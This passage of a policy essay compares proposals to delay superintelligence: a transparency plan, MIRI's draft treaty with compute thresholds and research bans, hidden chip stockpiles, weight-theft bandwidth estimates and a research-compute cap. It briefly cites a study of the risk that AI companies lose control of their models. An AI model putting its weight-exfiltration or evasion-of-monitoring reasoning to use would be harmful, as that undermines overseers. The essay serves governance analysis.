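1.4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 16 days.

But the thief would have to hide the weights inside reports that anyone can read. If the thief could use a thousandth of the traffic without being noticed, stealing the weights would take about 44 years. The separate data centres that run the finished models for customers need their own copies of the weights, so they would need good security too.

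Plan A therefore accepts premise 1 for algorithms but not for weights. The governments also limit how fast companies' algorithms improve and let them use more chips instead. A co-author explains in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that this is because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning after release. Experts everywhere see the results and start arguing. Chinese and American regulators disagree, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at each other, and eventually both countries ban the method.

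According to the critique, the plan is incomplete because it leaves each government able to destroy the other's data centres but has no procedure for settling a dispute before it gets that far. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better arrangement, but that even this one is better than none. That seems right, but a government asked to leave its economy vulnerable to a rival would probably want a written procedure for settling disputes.

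### What Plan S prohibits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers include Barnett, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Larsen and Dean, who are among Plan A's authors, call it Plan S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

| Training | Rule |
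|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. The treaty has a separate limit on further training because 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP already existed by mid-2025, and no treaty can recall the ones with open weights. This limit would stop large improvements to those models but not small changes. For instance, fine-tuning K3 on 1,000 examples would take less than a hundredth of the compute at which approval is required.

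People could keep using existing models, but governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

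The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. An international technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

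Officials would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to follow. They admit that a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

Their reason for restricting research is the product rule. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. To give the same protection after four years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100e to

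16 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 0.2 H100e.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so at sixfold growth inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the research ban would be difficult to apply. In the United States it would cover papers and readable source code, which Rozenshtein treats as protected speech. Scher and colleagues cite the American rule that nuclear weapons data are secret from the moment somebody produces them, but the government dropped the *Progressive* case, which tested that rule, before the Supreme Court could decide it.

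Still, a ban could slow research even if some determined people carried on at home. Most researchers want legal, paid work, and much of what they do needs a large company's computers, so a ban that ended those jobs would probably prevent much of the progress.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithms | Public, but governments slow the work and ban some methods | Monitored or banned |
| Large training runs | Allowed up to a limit that rises over time | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
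| Weights of new models | Locked in secure data centres | No large new models |
| Number of chips | Keeps growing | Governments may cap production |
| Length of the delay | Until about 2040 | Possibly decades |

### How many chips a government could hide

Either treaty could fail if one side kept a secret stock of chips. Plan A estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. Its median estimate for the hidden stock is 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), before allowing for the chance of discovery. One branch of the scenario assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. At the recent growth rate reported by Epoch AI, the world total would be above 300 million by then.

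500,000 H100e can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, so the project could complete about 60 training runs of that size in a year using only 0.25% of the world's compute.

Yet the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. They compare it with the rest of the world, where about half the chips, or 100 million H100e, are working on AI research. The hidden project has a two-hundredth as much. If it had as many researchers, the formula that Tadepalli used would put its rate of progress at

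(1 ÷ 200)^0.45 ≈ 0.09

of the world's. It would need about 11 years to do what everyone else could do in one. This agrees well with the authors' estimate, but it isn't independent support, because the formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who is one of them.

The comparison also makes the plan look slightly better than it is, since no single lab has all the world's research chips. Compared with a lab that has a fifth of them, the hidden project would move at about 19 per cent of the lab's speed and need five years. Both figures leave out anything the project learns from other people's research.

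Hiding so many chips would be hard. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100e. If so, the project would need more than 50 sites to avoid detection. If the chips were H100s, the sites would together draw about 700 megawatts. Unlike a smuggler, a government can build underground and control who visits, but thousands of people would have to keep the secret.

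### What Kaplan's disclosure does to Plan A

Plan A came out five months before Kaplan disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Each attempt at 10²⁶ FLOP would take the hidden project six days, compared with two months at 10²⁷. At present, the project would also have to rediscover Anthropic's methods, which are mostly secret. Plan A would publish those methods, though much of the training data would remain unavailable.

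A hidden project might therefore catch up with the best models of 2026 soon after the deal began. That alone would not defeat the plan, which is mainly concerned with much more powerful systems. The disclosure is a bigger problem for the plan's policy on algorithms. Plan A calls for most future growth to come from extra chips, so regulators would have to hold back the algorithmic work that, by Kaplan's account, has produced most of the recent improvement.

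Kaplan also thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, which supports the claim that a hidden project would progress slowly on its own. The disclosure mostly strengthens Plan S's case for restricting research. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, developers could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half years, and the treaty's limit on training would no longer stop them.

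### When hidden projects can read the research

The most obvious objection to Plan A is that a published algorithm reaches a hidden project as soon as it reaches everyone else. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares three ways of handling this and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. If the leaked share applies to orders of magnitude, a tenfold gain in the labs' efficiency would help the hidden project as follows.

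| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Hidden project's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 4.7-fold |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can leave, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% | 3-fold |
| Researchers and auditors stay on the site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | 14% | 1.4-fold |

Many algorithms are simple enough to memorise, so keeping them secret would mean confining the people who know them. Even then, outsiders couldn't properly check what was going on. The authors prefer to publish because they worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. They say they are not security experts and would like some to redo the estimates. By their figures, the middle option would cut the hidden project's gain by about a third, and it isn't clear that publishing is worth losing that reduction.

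A harder problem is that someone might discover a far more efficient way to build AI than any in use. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader argued that researchers who can talk freely will probably find and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Rules about giant data centres would then be nearly useless. The reader wanted security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they know.

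One of the authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. But the author was still open to them if governments had the will and someone found a way to limit the damage. Another reader asked how secrecy would help if both governments knew the method, since each could then run it without telling the other. The first reader agreed that this would still be very dangerous and hoped only for more time.

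The evidence on such a method is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues' results make a sudden breakthrough on small computers seem less likely, but many of the innovations on Barnett's list needed little compute. Plan A would at least alert regulators to a dangerous method, but it would alert everyone else too. Plan S might prevent the discovery, or it might result in a small private group making it with nobody watching.

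### Chips that could return to research

Davidson raises a different objection, reported in *Additional research for Plan A*. Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing while rules stop people from using most of it for the most dangerous research. Davidson compares these chips to "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, governments could quickly turn them to that research, and AI might then advance faster than if there had never been a deal. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 42 minutes.

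The authors' post accepts that this is worth studying and suggests a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, prefers this version and guesses that tight limits on chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. This is close to Lipson's reasoning about gunpowder.

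But a hidden stock of chips matters more when the world has fewer chips. The hidden project's 500,000 H100e are 0.25 per cent of 200 million but would be 5 per cent of 10 million. A government that limits the legal supply to reduce the danger of a collapse therefore has to search harder for illegal chips.

Plan S also carries some risk, because it leaves existing chips in use. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the treaty could act quickly with those chips, whereas without them it might need a decade or more to rebuild the chip industry from nothing. The plan keeps the chips because people benefit from running today's models. As a last resort, the treaty would allow cyber or military attacks on sites where somebody is developing superintelligence.

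### Cotra's case for openness

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) argues from her experience at METR, where she had just run a study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to show in advance how every question related to that risk, so it could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail.

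Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see everything the companies had shared. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations the small group had missed. Cotra thinks this is a poor way to study a subject that nobody understands well. If the research were public, outsiders could explore it without knowing beforehand what they would find, and governments would have a better idea of which practices to ban.

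She also argues that the rules would be much easier to check. Anyone could see whether a company was following them, including researchers at its competitors, who know what to look for and have a strong incentive to report violations. Regulators would not need to foresee every loophole, because outsiders could point out when a company broke the spirit of a rule.

This is a good argument for openness about declared data centres, but that openness doesn't help anyone find a hidden one. The argument also depends on companies continuing to do research that may embarrass them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that a lab might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it couldn't keep the results private. But a lab would have less reason to race for a risky new method if its rivals could copy it immediately.

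Cotra calls full transparency "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects outside auditors will have to work with less than full transparency.

Plan A's monitoring would also reach ordinary users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that only 100,000 H100e worldwide could run models under a firm promise not to record what people asked, and that the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models. An author replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without that ban. Those changes would considerably ease the burden on lawful users but make misuse harder to catch.

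### Moving compute away from research

Larsen and Dean proposed a 15 per cent cap on research compute in November 2026. Companies could adopt it without a treaty and without publishing their algorithms.

Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean suggest that the company also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those it says do not advance capabilities.

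Sorting the jobs is the hard part, because an experiment to make a model safer may also make it more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any experiment that does both towards the cap. A company could still mislabel its work or run some of it on someone else's chips. Larsen and Dean argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even when companies have strong reasons to cheat.

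If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using 15 per cent might be using 21. In their example, the company starts at 64 per cent. By Tadepalli's formula, a cut to 15 per cent would slow progress to 52 per cent of its earlier speed, and a cut to 21 per cent would slow it to 61 per cent. Cheating on that scale would weaken the cap but not make it pointless.

The cap controls how companies use chips without restricting the supply, so it costs lawful users much less than a limit on sales would. In one version of the example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, so companies keep earning money from the chips. But Davidson's objection still applies, because a company could move the chips back to research very quickly.

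The growing supply also wears the cap down. If a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15 per cent of the new total will equal 64 per cent of the old one after

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.6 years.

From then on, the company would have more research compute than before the cap, but much less than it would have had without the cap. Larsen and Dean doubt that the year they expect to gain is enough, and they want governments to use it to put something like Plan A or Plan S in place.
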